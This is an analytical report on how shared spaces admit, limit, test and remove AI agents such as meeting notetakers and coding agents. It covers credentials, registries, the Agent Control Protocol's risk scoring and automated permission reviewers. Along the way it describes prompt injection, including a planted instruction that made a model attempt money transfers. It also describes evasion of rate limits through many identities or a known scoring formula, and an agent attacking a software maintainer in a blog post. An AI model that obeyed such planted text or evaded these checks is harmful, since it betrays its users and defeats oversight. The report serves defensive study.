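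Refusals may also be more common at entry. A developer has chosen her coding agent and wants it to finish the job, whereas a host is often dealing with somebody else's agent and may get nothing from it. A request to enter also resembles a plan, since it comes before the work and covers much of it. If it described the agent's purpose and conduct as clearly as a good plan does, gatekeepers might give it the attention that leads users to reject 39% of plans. Current consent screens list permissions instead, which makes them more like a command.

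Other differences could make people refuse entry less often than they refuse commands. Turning away a client's notetaker can offend the client, whereas turning down a command offends nobody. The Salesforce thefts, which did involve entry, show that a gatekeeper may also face someone trying to persuade her.

Neither 13.6% nor any of the other rates is therefore a reliable estimate of how many unwelcome agents a lobby or consent screen stops. The rates vary too much with the setting, even for single actions. People refused 45% of unsafe requests with Hossain and colleagues' plain prompt, where half the requests were unsafe, and a far smaller share in Anthropic's study, where there was one dangerous command in a session. Unwelcome agents are probably rare in most meetings, so Anthropic's study is the closer match in that respect.

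Rules of thumb learned from coding agents may also mislead people when they decide whether to admit an agent to a shared space. Developers watch for writing and deleting and are relaxed about read-only access, which makes sense when the main danger is a broken project. The harm people fear from a notetaker comes from what it hears and where it sends the recording. But because it doesn't change or delete anything in the meeting, it looks like one of the safest agents to admit by the developers' standard.

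## Identity, limits and removal after entry

A gatekeeper can correctly approve an agent that later changes into one she would have refused. Suppose that in March a company approves a notetaker that only transcribes. In June its maker moves it to a new model, rewrites its instructions and gives it a tool for sending email. Its name in the participant list and its allowlist entry stay the same, so nobody asks the gatekeeper again.

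The company that offers an agent may not control all of these changes. Anthropic's *Zoom for Claude*, the directory page for a connector between the two products, lists tools that can delete a meeting or add people to a shared file. The connector's developer chooses the tools, and Anthropic warns that it cannot verify the tools will stay the same.

An approval can also cover more occasions than the person who gave it had in mind, as Teams users found when their notetakers joined later meetings automatically. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Meetings, now in beta* (2026) describes an auto-join setting and a lasting permission for connected tools such as a user's files. Claude asks the user the first time it needs these tools, and her approval then lasts. However, Claude asks again whenever someone makes the request aloud, to confirm who is speaking. Everyone on the call can see Claude's answers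 in the chat, so a permission that a user gave among close colleagues could expose material from her files to a much larger group a month later.

Another agent may use copied credentials to act under the approved agent's name. An agent that the gatekeeper refused may come back with a new name and no history.

### What credentials can prove

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviews about 80 sources on how to identify agents. It distinguishes four things that people tend to confuse: the trained model, the configured agent, the running copy of the program, and the authority a person has delegated to it. A credential for one of these proves little about the others.

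Identifying the running program is the most mature part. Under a standard called SPIFFE, a service inspects a program before giving it a short-lived certificate. It can check, for example, which system account the program runs under and whether its code matches a registered fingerprint. The payments company Block uses SPIFFE and related standards in production. Some newer tokens require a fresh signature from the agent's private key with each request, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

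An extension to OAuth, the usual standard for connecting apps to accounts, can record a user and the agent acting for her in separate fields. The service that receives a request can then tell that an agent made it, and for whom. This works for one handover, but if the agent passes the work to a second agent, which passes it to a third, no standard in production lets the service check who authorised the third. Each handover should also narrow the permissions, but services have no common vocabulary for comparing them.

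| What a gatekeeper may want to know | What credentials could prove in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is this the program that its operator registered? | Yes, with standards in production use |
| Which user is it acting for? | Yes, after one handover |
| Who authorised an agent that another agent brought in? | No production standard, only drafts |
| Is this the only copy using the credential? | Not reliably; special hardware makes copying harder |
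| Is it still following its sponsor's instructions? | No |

The last row matters most when an agent reads material from strangers. Text hidden in a document can redirect an agent during a meeting, and the agent's certificate stays valid because its program hasn't changed.

A notetaker joining a meeting normally has one sponsor and one maker, and existing technology could identify both. Otsuka and colleagues' conclusion that the identity systems built for people have broken down for agents therefore seems too strong for a meeting lobby. A bigger obstacle is that many organisations don't use the technology. In a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, which Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. If five agents share a key, an administrator can't tell which of them did something, and can't cancel the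 key for one without locking out the other four.

### Asking again when the agent changes

Making the credential lapse when the agent changes is one way to tie an approval to the agent that later acts. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal that puts a fingerprint of the model and the software version into the agent's identity document. Any change to the model then invalidates the identity, and the agent needs a new one.

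Requiring re-approval after every update could easily bring back alert fatigue. Suppose a company admits 20 outside agents and each gets two updates a month. The gatekeeper would receive 480 requests for re-approval a year, nearly all for changes that don't matter to her. If she had to re-approve an agent only when an update added a capability, and one update in 20 did, she would receive 24 requests a year.

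Capabilities are a sensible trigger for review because they limit what an agent can do to the people around it, but the agent's operator usually declares them. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents find and call each other, an agent publishes a card listing its skills. A signature can show who published the card and that nobody has altered it, but no third party confirms that the list is complete. An operator who adds a tool without updating the card would not trigger a review.

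A new model can also change how an agent behaves, even if its list of capabilities stays the same. Wikipedia's reviewers could repeat the trial, but a meeting host can't test a notetaker herself, so she depends on whoever maintains the allowlist to do it.

Another approach attaches rules of conduct to the agent's identity and has software enforce them while the agent runs. If the agent breaks a rule, the software corrects it or shuts it down. This would catch a transcription agent that started sending email, whatever the cause, but not an agent that followed its rules while serving the wrong person.

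### Registries and what they cost

A credential makes an agent accountable only if it leads to somebody who can answer for what the agent does. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses "thin" identity to mean a link from each of an agent's actions to a human principal. "Thick" identity means telling one agent from another, which is harder because agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. The paper describes a hypothetical household in 2030 whose agent makes 17 copies of itself and enlists other companies' agents to speed up the internet connection. The group ends up using a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the route.

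Thin identity, meaning knowledge of who is responsible for an agent, is enough for most admission checks. A host has little reason to care which of many identical copies of a notetaker is taking the notes.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a registry that would supply this link. Each agent would be registered to one or more identified legal persons, and its authority to act could be revoked. The paper argues that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly granted the authority. Arbel and colleagues propose a more ambitious arrangement in which AI systems run a new kind of company that people own, and a digital certificate marks each of the company's acts. They expect too few people to adopt it voluntarily, so they would require it by law.

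An anonymous person's agent attacked a matplotlib maintainer in a blog post. A registry would have given the maintainer someone to contact, but only if the agent's operator had registered. Someone who runs an agent anonymously is unlikely to register unless shared spaces turn unregistered agents away.

Such a rule reduces privacy. Even if a registry kept sponsors' names confidential, each check would leave a record of which agent sought entry, where and when. Cryptographic proofs can let an agent show that it holds a valid credential without revealing its contents, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that these proofs don't hide the pattern of checks. For a personal notetaker, that pattern is close to a list of its owner's meetings, including any with a lawyer or a union.

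Small developers would also find registration harder than big companies, which have staff to issue, renew and cancel credentials. Otsuka and colleagues warn that strict requirements end up selecting for resources more than for trustworthiness, and that people whose agents are blocked carry on through channels nobody monitors. In a meeting, they would probably use a recorder on a laptop instead.

These drawbacks make a universal requirement hard to justify for ordinary meetings or small software projects, where a known participant who takes responsibility for the agent would do nearly as well. The requirement is much easier to justify for agents that can move money or access many people's records. Otsuka and colleagues similarly suggest asking for strong credentials only where the risk is high, with an easier route for small deployments. A registry could also keep a sponsor's name secret until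 someone showed that the agent had caused harm, but everyone would then have to trust whoever held the name.

### Limits that come with admission

A gatekeeper can restrict an agent's actions even without being able to predict them. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) specifies a permission token that combines the usual restrictions. The token lists the permitted action and resource, whether the agent may pass the permission to another agent and how many times, and an expiry time, without which the token is invalid.

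An equivalent for a notetaker might let it transcribe one project's weekly meeting as long as the invitation list stays the same. The host would decide once for the series and again when somebody new joined, because her reasons for agreeing might no longer hold.

Read-only access protects a wiki or a code project well but does little to prevent leaks. In a meeting or a mailbox, a useful limit would restrict what the agent can access and where it can send its output.

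Some limits take effect when circumstances change. In its announcement of 12 November 2026, Anthropic confirmed reports that Claude leaves a Google Meet call by default when an outside guest joins. If an administrator has allowed it to stay, Claude posts a notice in the call's chat but doesn't reply to messages there. What the guests say goes into the notes and transcript, which Anthropic makes available to people in the host's organisation.

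Other notetakers leave for different reasons. According to Metaview's *Google Meet*, its bot stays until everyone has gone, the host ends the call, or there has been a long silence (five minutes may be enough). These rules detect the end of a meeting, and an outsider's arrival doesn't trigger them. A host who knows only that a notetaker "leaves automatically" should find out what makes it leave.

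Claude's rule depends on recognising an outsider, which may be hard when someone dials in by phone or uses a personal account. The rule also protects the guest better than it protects the earlier conversation, which Claude has already transcribed.

### The Agent Control Protocol

Most of these limits apply to each request separately. Under the Agent Control Protocol, each decision also depends on the agent's past actions. The protocol covers actions such as payments and file access, not entry to a space, but a lobby could use the same method.

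Fernandez defines admission as a function, *f*(*S*, *E*). *E* is the request, which specifies the agent, the action, the resource and the time. *S* is the agent's state just before the request. It consists of the number of recent denials, the number of times the agent has made each type of request, the end time of any cooling-off period, and the record of earlier decisions. The function approves the request, escalates it to a person, or denies it. The same state and request always produce the same result.

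A request goes through these steps:

1. The agent proves its identity by signing a fresh challenge with its private key, and presents a valid permission token.
2. The protocol looks up the agent's state. If a cooling-off period is running, it blocks the request without considering it further.
3. Otherwise it calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the type of action, the sensitivity of the resource, the context, the agent's history over the past day and any unusual pattern of requests. A total above 100 counts as 100.
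4. At the standard setting, it approves a score below 40, escalates a score from 40 to 69, and denies a score of 70 or more.
5. It records the decision and updates the agent's state. Three denials within ten minutes start a cooling-off period.
6. If it has approved the request, it issues a single-use token for that one action.

In Fernandez's example values, a payment starts with 35 points and reading starts with none. A sensitive resource adds 15 points and a restricted one adds 45. A payment from a sensitive account therefore scores 50 and goes to a person for approval, but reading sensitive data scores 15 and gets approved automatically. An organisation worried mainly about leaks would need to raise the scores for reading.

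To test the effect of memory, Fernandez sent the protocol 500 identical requests for a transfer, each worth 35 points if considered alone. A version with the same scoring but no memory approved all 500. The full protocol responded like this:

| Requests | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Approved | The score was 35 |
| 3–10 | Escalated | Repetition added 15 points |
| 11–13 | Denied | The high rate of requests added another 20 |
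| 14–500 | Blocked | Three denials had started the cooling-off period |

The contrast is dramatic but almost inevitable, since a system without memory has to give identical requests the same answer. It shows that some limits require memory, but not whether these thresholds would suit real agents, some of which have good reason to repeat requests.

Fernandez found a flaw in an earlier version, which counted all of an agent's requests together. Eleven harmless reads of public data raised the score of a later, unrelated transfer from 50 to 70, so the transfer was denied instead of escalated. The revised version counts requests separately for each combination of action and resource, which removed the false denial and still stopped repeated requests of the same kind.

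A short trial tested the protocol with a real language model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The result of a weather lookup contained a planted instruction to send money to an attacker. The model obeyed it twice, and the protocol denied both transfers. It also denied the one legitimate transfer, $50 to a savings account, because its score depended on the type of action and resource and ignored the amount and the recipient. That third denial triggered a cooling-off period, which locked the agent out for five minutes. Anyone able to plant such text could lock out a useful agent in the same way.

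Other tests found two weaknesses in the protocol. When Fernandez made ten slightly different requests, the protocol escalated all ten and denied none, so the cooling-off period never began and every request would have gone to a human reviewer. A simulated adversary who knew the whole scoring formula avoided triggering the limits. Fernandez's answer is a monitor that raises an alarm when requests trigger the limits less and less often.

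A meeting lobby could adopt the cooling-off period fairly easily. If a host refuses a bot three times in ten minutes, the software could stop passing on its requests, so the bot could not get in by asking until the host gave up or clicked the wrong button.

### Coming back under another name

A cooling-off period works only if the system recognises the agent when it returns. In the Agent Control Protocol, an agent's identifier comes from its cryptographic key, so an agent with a new key has a new identifier and a clean record. Fernandez reports that an attacker with *N* identities can make 3*N* high-risk requests before the protocol has blocked them all, so ten identities allow 30 requests instead of three. Fernandez suggests remedies outside the protocol, such as a limit on all requests for a shared resource or a way of grouping related identities.

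Counting refusals against the agent's owner would help more than trying to recognise the agent, because agents are easy to copy but a company can't easily get a new legal identity. The protocol offers a starting point, since it requires an institution to sign each agent's permission token. If one institution's agents kept returning after refusals, the gatekeeper could stop accepting that institution's signatures.

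She would have to choose the right owner to block, though, because a popular notetaker has one maker and thousands of users. If one user keeps sending it to meetings where nobody wants it, blocking that user's agents, as Zoom's link between app and user would allow, makes more sense than blocking the maker and shutting out everyone else who uses it. If she objects to what the maker does with recordings, blocking one user won't help, because the next user's bot will send its recordings to the same company.

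Where anyone can open an account, a wiki or software project may be unable to identify either kind of owner. It then has to judge the newcomer's work, or limit what new accounts can do until they have built up a record. Both responses also slow down honest newcomers, who have no record either.

### Removing an agent

Who can remove an agent depends on who controls the space. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. When one organisation governs all the agents in a system, it can stop any of them. When several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, none can stop another's agents, so each relies on the agreement. The open internet has no central authority. The host of a call often has only partial control, since she can eject a visiting bot but can't switch off its auto-join setting or close its account with its maker.

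Ejecting a bot takes seconds once somebody has noticed it. Withdrawing an agent's access to a workspace can take longer, because the services it uses may keep accepting its token until the token expires. If an agent receives a one-hour token at 10:00 and an administrator cancels its access at 10:05, the agent can keep working for another 55 minutes in any service that isn't notified. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this gap, as does the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, a standard under which the token's issuer immediately notifies subscribed services.

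The administrator also has to deal with any agents that the first agent brought in. Under the Agent Control Protocol, revoking an agent's token automatically cancels every permission derived from that token. Without such a link, she would have to find the other agents herself, which is difficult because there is no standard for long chains of delegation.

Revocation stops only later actions. Fernandez acknowledges that the protocol can't reverse anything an agent completed before the revocation reached the system checking its permissions. Whether someone else can reverse it depends on the action. Wikipedia editors can restore the earlier version of a page, and developers can undo a bad code change, but a bank transfer may be permanent.

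Copied information is the hardest to get back. Claude saves a transcript of a meeting, a summary and descriptions of what was on the screen, though not the audio. People in the organisation can share these records with colleagues, and Anthropic plans to let users send transcripts to other companies' products, including Otter and Fireflies.ai. If a host ejects a notetaker after 40 minutes, she may still have to ask its owner, its maker and anyone who received the transcript to delete the transcript, and she can't confirm that they did.

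For this kind of harm, delaying the release of a transcript could help more than removing the bot faster. The company that makes a notetaker could hold each transcript until the host released it at the end of the call. A host who noticed the bot late, or realised afterwards that the discussion had become confidential, could keep the transcript from the bot's owner. The company would already have the text, so participants would still have to trust it to delete what the host refused to release.

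## Calculating and testing what a check stops

Nobody can reliably take back a transcript once it has left the meeting, so it matters how often a check keeps an unwelcome agent out. The probability that the check stops a single attempt is roughly *b* = *r* × *h*, where *r* is the share of unwelcome agents the check recognises and *h* is the share of those that the gatekeeper refuses.

An agent that makes *k* attempts stays out only if all of them fail. If the check stops each attempt with probability *b*, independently of the others, the agent gets in with probability 1 − *b*ᵏ.

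Suppose a lobby recognises 80% of unwelcome bots and the host refuses 89% of those, the rate at which Anthropic's classifier blocked dangerous commands. Then *b* is 0.8 × 0.89 = 0.712, so 28.8% of unwelcome bots get in at the first attempt and about 64% within three. If the lobby recognises every bot but the host refuses only 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's human testers, 86.4% get in at the first attempt. The third row below uses the rate at which Yan's case-by-case group refused overreaching actions.

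| Coverage | Refusal rate | Get in at one attempt | Get in within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 28.8% | 63.9% |
| 100% | 89% | 11.0% | 29.5% |
| 80% | 59.7% | 52.2% | 89.1% |
| 100% | 13.6% | 86.4% | 99.7% |

The 80% coverage is an assumption and the refusal rates come from prompts about single actions, so these results only illustrate the formula.

The formula shows where an improvement would help most. In the first row, detecting every bot would cut entry at one attempt from 28.8% to 11%. A host who made no mistakes would cut it only to 20%, because she can't refuse bots that go undetected. In the last row, detection is already perfect, so only better decisions by the host could reduce entry.

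### When attempts are not independent

Repeated attempts often fail or succeed for the same reason. If the lobby can't recognise a particular bot today, it probably won't recognise it tomorrow. If detection gives the same result every time but the host decides afresh, the chance of getting in within *k* attempts is 1 − *r* × *h*ᵏ. For three attempts in the first row, that is 44% instead of 64%.

Hosts also differ in how often they refuse bots. If half of them refuse every unwelcome bot and the other half refuse none, the average refusal rate is 50%. A bot that tries the same host three times still has only a 50% chance of getting in, because that host's answer never changes, but a bot that tries three different hosts has an 87.5% chance of getting into at least one meeting.

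A host can also tire of refusing repeated requests. If she refuses 89% of bots the first time, 70% of those that ask again and 50% of those that ask a third time, 69% of bots that ask up to three times get in, even when the lobby recognises them all. The independent formula, which assumes she refuses 89% each time, would give 29.5%. A cooling-off period after a refusal therefore helps more when a host tires than when she is consistent.

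### Right and wrong refusals

A check that keeps out unwelcome agents also refuses some acceptable ones. Suppose a gatekeeper receives 1,000 requests, 1% of them from unwelcome agents. If she refuses 90% of the unwelcome agents and 5% of the acceptable ones, she correctly refuses nine of the 10 unwelcome agents and wrongly refuses about 50 of the 990 acceptable ones. Even with these seemingly low error rates, only about 15% of her refusals are correct.

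She makes 5.5 wrong refusals for each right one, so this could still be a good policy if admitting an unwelcome agent does more than 5.5 times as much harm as refusing an acceptable one. That is probably true for a confidential board meeting, but it may not be for a weekly catch-up.

A more general version of this rule comes from signal detection theory, which studies how people pick out rare signals from noise. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to score how well people check an AI's work. Applied to admission, the rule is to refuse an agent when the probability of seeing the evidence from an unwelcome agent, divided by the probability of seeing it from an acceptable one, exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the ratio of acceptable to unwelcome agents, multiplied by the harm of a wrong refusal divided by the harm of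 a wrong admission.

If there are 99 acceptable agents for each unwelcome one, and a wrong admission is as bad as a wrong refusal, the host should refuse an agent only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely to come from an unwelcome agent as from an acceptable one. For a label that every bot carries, that ratio is 1. But if a wrong admission is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold falls to 0.99, and the host should refuse any bot she knows nothing about.

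Gatekeepers are unlikely to learn this rule from experience, because they hear about some of their mistakes far more often than others. The sponsors of the 50 acceptable agents complain, but nobody tells the host that her nine correct refusals were right, and she may never learn about the one unwelcome agent she admitted. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, points out that overseers interpret warning signs in light of their experience and the downsides they see in errors and interventions. This host's experience suggests that refusing is usually a mistake.

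Suppose she becomes less strict, and now refuses 1% of acceptable agents and half of the unwelcome ones. She admits five unwelcome agents instead of one, but she seems to have improved because complaints fall from about 50 to about 10.

### The approval rate

An organisation might hope to spot rubber-stamping by looking at how often its gatekeepers approve. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are unwelcome. Three very different gatekeepers can have the same approval rate:

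| Gatekeeper | Unwelcome agents refused | Acceptable agents refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Catches half | 15 | 15 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random | About 1 | About 29 | 97% |

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users click through reflexively. They may well do so, but Anthropic's experiment with a planted command is better evidence, because the approval rate would be the same if users read every prompt and 3% deserved refusal.

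The approval rate is more informative if someone knows from another source what share of requests are unwelcome. If 3% are unwelcome, a gatekeeper who approves 99% of all requests has refused at most a third of the unwelcome ones. But an organisation that knew this share would already have solved most of the measurement problem.

Approval rates can also make a strict check look lax. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on US government requests for surveillance, was known for approving over 99% of applications. Its presiding judge explained in a letter to the Senate that this figure counted only final applications (Walton, 2013). Government lawyers first submitted a draft, and often changed or withdrew it after hearing that a judge would not approve it. From July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters.

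Walton had an interest in defending his court, and he conceded that deciding which changes were substantial could be a judgment call. A changed application may also still not have deserved approval. Even so, the letter shows why an admission log should record the conditions a gatekeeper imposed and the requests that sponsors withdrew.

People can also scrutinize agents at a point other than approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. Similarly, a host who admits nearly every bot and ejects the bad ones might be paying attention, although ejecting a notetaker may come too late.

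### Designing a planted test

A planted test avoids the main problem with the approval rate because whoever plants the request already knows the right answer. Suppose a company's rules tell hosts to refuse any outside notetaker that nobody in the meeting has claimed. Its security team could send a bot that fits this description to an internal meeting and set it to record nothing. If the host admitted the bot, the team could leave it in the participant list for a few minutes to measure how long someone took to remove it.

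The request must give a careful host some way to recognise that it breaks the rules. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, require that a careful candidate can get full marks on every question, so that even hard questions are answerable. The security team could apply the same standard by showing the request to a few colleagues and giving them plenty of time. If they can't tell that it breaks the rules, a host who approves it may not have been careless.

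Some of the planted bots should be acceptable, or the tests would teach people to be suspicious instead of accurate.

An obvious fake can also make a check look better than it is. Peh and colleagues first screened 16 questions against a candidate who simply copied the AI's answer. Ten defeated that candidate through the work itself, but only three of those held up in every condition against the best shortcuts the researchers could devise. A company that tests its hosts with a bot called "Unknown Recorder" could likewise overestimate its check. It should also test with the most convincing unwelcome bot it expects, and repeat the tests when the lobby's design changes.

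### How often to test, and when

Airport security has the most experience with planted tests. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Software added a threat to the X-ray images of 2.9% of bags, and the average screener saw 345 in half a year.

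Even so, telling good screeners from bad ones took many tests. A reliability of 0.7 required an average of 125 tests per screener, and a reliability of 0.9 required 481. At 0.7, 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. Experts recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for someone.

A meeting host could never take that many. If she gets 100 requests a year and 3% are tests, she will face only three. Scores from so few tests are mostly luck. A host who refuses 80% of unwelcome bots in the long run has a 26% chance of missing at least two out of five. An organisation therefore shouldn't use these results to punish individuals, but it can pool them to learn about hosts in general, for example by testing 100 hosts once each.

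The tests also need to cover the times when people are most likely to make mistakes. Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so a company that tested only the first few prompts would probably get too favourable a result. A better test would choose the times at random and record how many requests each person had already answered. Meeting hosts may be most likely to make mistakes on the last call of the day or when six people are waiting.

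Frequent tests can change the behaviour they measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for rare letters among similar shapes. When the researchers added trials that always contained a target, followed by feedback, the students also found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials. In one experiment, the share they found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The benefit seemed to come from a sense that targets were more common, not from the feedback alone.

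Frequent tests are useful for keeping hosts alert, but they will make hosts' normal performance look better than it is. A company could run a few tests first to get a baseline and then decide whether to test regularly.

### How much a result proves

The 95% confidence interval for Anthropic's 13.6% (143 of 1,053 testers refused) is roughly 12% to 16%. If 14 of 100 testers had refused, the estimate would have been almost the same, but the interval would have been about 9% to 22%. These intervals account only for sampling error, not for any difference between the test and real work.

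If an organisation wants to be 95% confident that its gatekeepers miss fewer than 10% of unwelcome requests like those in the test, 29 refusals in a row are enough. If the gatekeepers missed 10%, the chance of 29 refusals in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, which is under 5%. Twenty-eight refusals would not be enough, because the chance would be 5.2%.

To show that the miss rate is below *m*, the organisation needs ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *m*) tests in a row without a miss, rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a miss rate below 5%, it needs 59 refusals in a row. Ten in a row show only that the rate is below 26%, as Peh and colleagues calculate, and five show only that it is below 45%.

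A single miss in 46 tests also supports a miss rate below 10%. But the organisation has to choose the number of tests beforehand. If it keeps testing until it gets 29 refusals in a row, the streak is much weaker evidence, because even mediocre gatekeepers will eventually have such a streak.

These figures concern only the refusal rate. If half of all unwelcome agents never appear in the lobby as bots, hosts who refuse every bot they see still stop only half. To measure coverage, the organisation needs a separate test, in which it sends harmless agents of the kinds it expects and counts how many the lobby labels correctly. The test will still leave out any kind of agent that the organisation did not think to send.

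### Deceiving gatekeepers

A planted test deceives the person who takes it. In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers tested the volunteers who review changes to Linux, the open-source operating system, by sending them deliberately flawed code. Cook (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, quotes an advisory board's finding that the researchers used false identities. According to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the researchers sent four changes, one of which turned out to be valid, and none passed review.

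The test still did harm, because Linux developers no longer knew which of the university's contributions to trust and reviewed its earlier ones again. According to a reader's comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), 85 people did the reviewing. The university apologised for the extra work and called the project "inappropriately designed".

Other readers of LWN, a news site about Linux, argued over how this differed from the fake phishing emails that many employers send their staff. One answered that a senior manager authorises such emails and that employees have usually accepted terms that allow monitoring, whereas the Linux volunteers had accepted no such terms.

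The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests using "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information to check that human review of AI decisions is meaningful. The ICO's *Human review* lists these exercises as an option, not a requirement.

Gatekeepers can consent to tests without knowing when one will come. Airport screeners know that the software tests them, and Anthropic's testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. A wiki or an open-source project could ask its reviewers first and exclude anyone who objected. In meetings, a fake bot in a call with a client would deceive the client as well as the host. Testing only in internal meetings avoids deceiving clients, but hosts there don't feel the social pressure to admit a client's notetaker, so the results will probably be too optimistic.

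### Artificial cases

Planted cases may be easier than real ones. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the artificial threats at one airport looked unrealistic. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on artificial threats with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the artificial threats also did better in the covert tests, but scores were higher overall on the artificial threats. Planted tests may therefore be better for tracking whether a check is improving than for measuring its exact refusal rate.

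Higher test scores don't always mean better detection. The airport's scores rose over the four years, but screeners may have come to recognise the pictures rather than become more skilled, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures each year. Hosts who talk to each other would learn a test bot's name much faster than screeners would learn the pictures.

People may also become alert only to what the tests contain. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students looked for two letters, and some groups had extra trials with only one of them. Those groups got better at finding that letter but not the other. If every planted bot comes from an unknown vendor, hosts may still overlook a familiar notetaker whose owner has left the call.

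Immediate feedback can also lead people to miss real threats. Screeners who see threats only as artificial images may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the software shows that it contains no test image. A host who learned straight away that a suspicious bot wasn't a test might likewise let it in. Giving her the results at the end of the week would avoid this.

### Other signs of a working check

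*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring how well people detect problems and intervene, how long they take, how demanding the work is, and how well things recover afterwards. Ordinary records can provide some of these measurements without deception, though each record has a weakness.

Decision time is the easiest measure to collect. Someone who approves a long request in one second hasn't read it, although she may have discussed the agent with its sponsor beforehand. A long decision time is only weak evidence that she read the request, since she may have been doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people take longer over more complex requests, which is more informative than the average time.

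Written reasons can show what the gatekeeper considered. The ICO asks organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. If gatekeepers had to give reasons only for refusals, an admission log would contain nothing about careless approvals, and refusing would become more work. Requiring reasons in both cases is fairer, but people soon learn a phrase that is always accepted. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, which is harder to fake.

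Refusals that are later reversed can reveal an overcautious gatekeeper. But sponsors appeal against refusals and hardly anyone appeals against admissions, so a gatekeeper who wants few reversals can approve more agents. A second person could instead review a random sample of all decisions without seeing what the gatekeeper decided. This works poorly when unwelcome agents are rare. If a gatekeeper admitted all 1,000 applicants and ten were unwelcome, a sample of 100 would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten.

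Incidents among admitted agents are the measure closest to what the check is supposed to prevent. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. These figures measure harm rather than approval clicks, but they apply only to flagged sessions, and people who chose different settings may have been doing different work.

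Most organisations will have too few known incidents for a comparison like this. Suppose a company admits ten unwelcome notetakers in a year, and each has a 5% chance of causing harm that somebody notices and traces back to it. The company has a 60% chance of recording no incidents that year, even though its hosts let in every unwelcome notetaker.

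## Automated gatekeepers and the decisions left to people

If a company tests its hosts and finds that they admit most of the agents they should refuse, it could take the decision away from them. The Teams setting that blocks detected bots does this with a fixed rule. Coding agents now have a more flexible substitute, a second AI model that reviews each request in place of the user. Anthropic began making this "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on 14 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, new versions use it by default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. The model reviews an agent's actions rather than deciding which agents may enter, but a lobby or workspace could use a similar design.

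### How auto mode decides

When the agent proposes an action in auto mode, Claude Code goes through these steps:

1. It applies the deny, ask and narrow allow rules that the user and her organisation have written, before the classifier sees anything.
2. It lets the agent read and search files. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, on the reasoning that developers can review those edits in the project's history.
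3. It sends almost everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, to the classifier. A fast first stage answers yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. An approved action runs. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without working around the block.
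6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running unattended, it stops.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier towards approval, and the tool output because it may contain a stranger's instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent found that job in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since added a few more facts to that input, such as whether a code repository is public.

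The default rules cover actions such as destroying data, weakening security, running untrusted code and interfering with other people's work. A direct and specific request from the user overrides most of them. According to Anthropic, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

Users cannot override hard refusals in auto mode. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination, and organisations can add others. A user who wants such an action has to run it herself or leave auto mode.

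### OpenAI's reviewer in Codex

Codex normally works inside a sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to act outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a separate Codex agent can answer these requests instead of the user. In May 2026, OpenAI still listed the user as the default reviewer.

OpenAI's reviewer receives more than Anthropic's classifier. It gets the agent's visible messages and relevant tool output, and it can occasionally look things up. It therefore has a better chance of finding out whose job "abc123" is, but it also reads material that could mislead it. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

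A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then reassesses the action, taking her approval into account, but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that type of denial.

Some of these requests resemble requests for admission. The reviewer can decide whether Codex may open a new website in the browser, but the user still has to approve an app on their computer before Codex can operate it.

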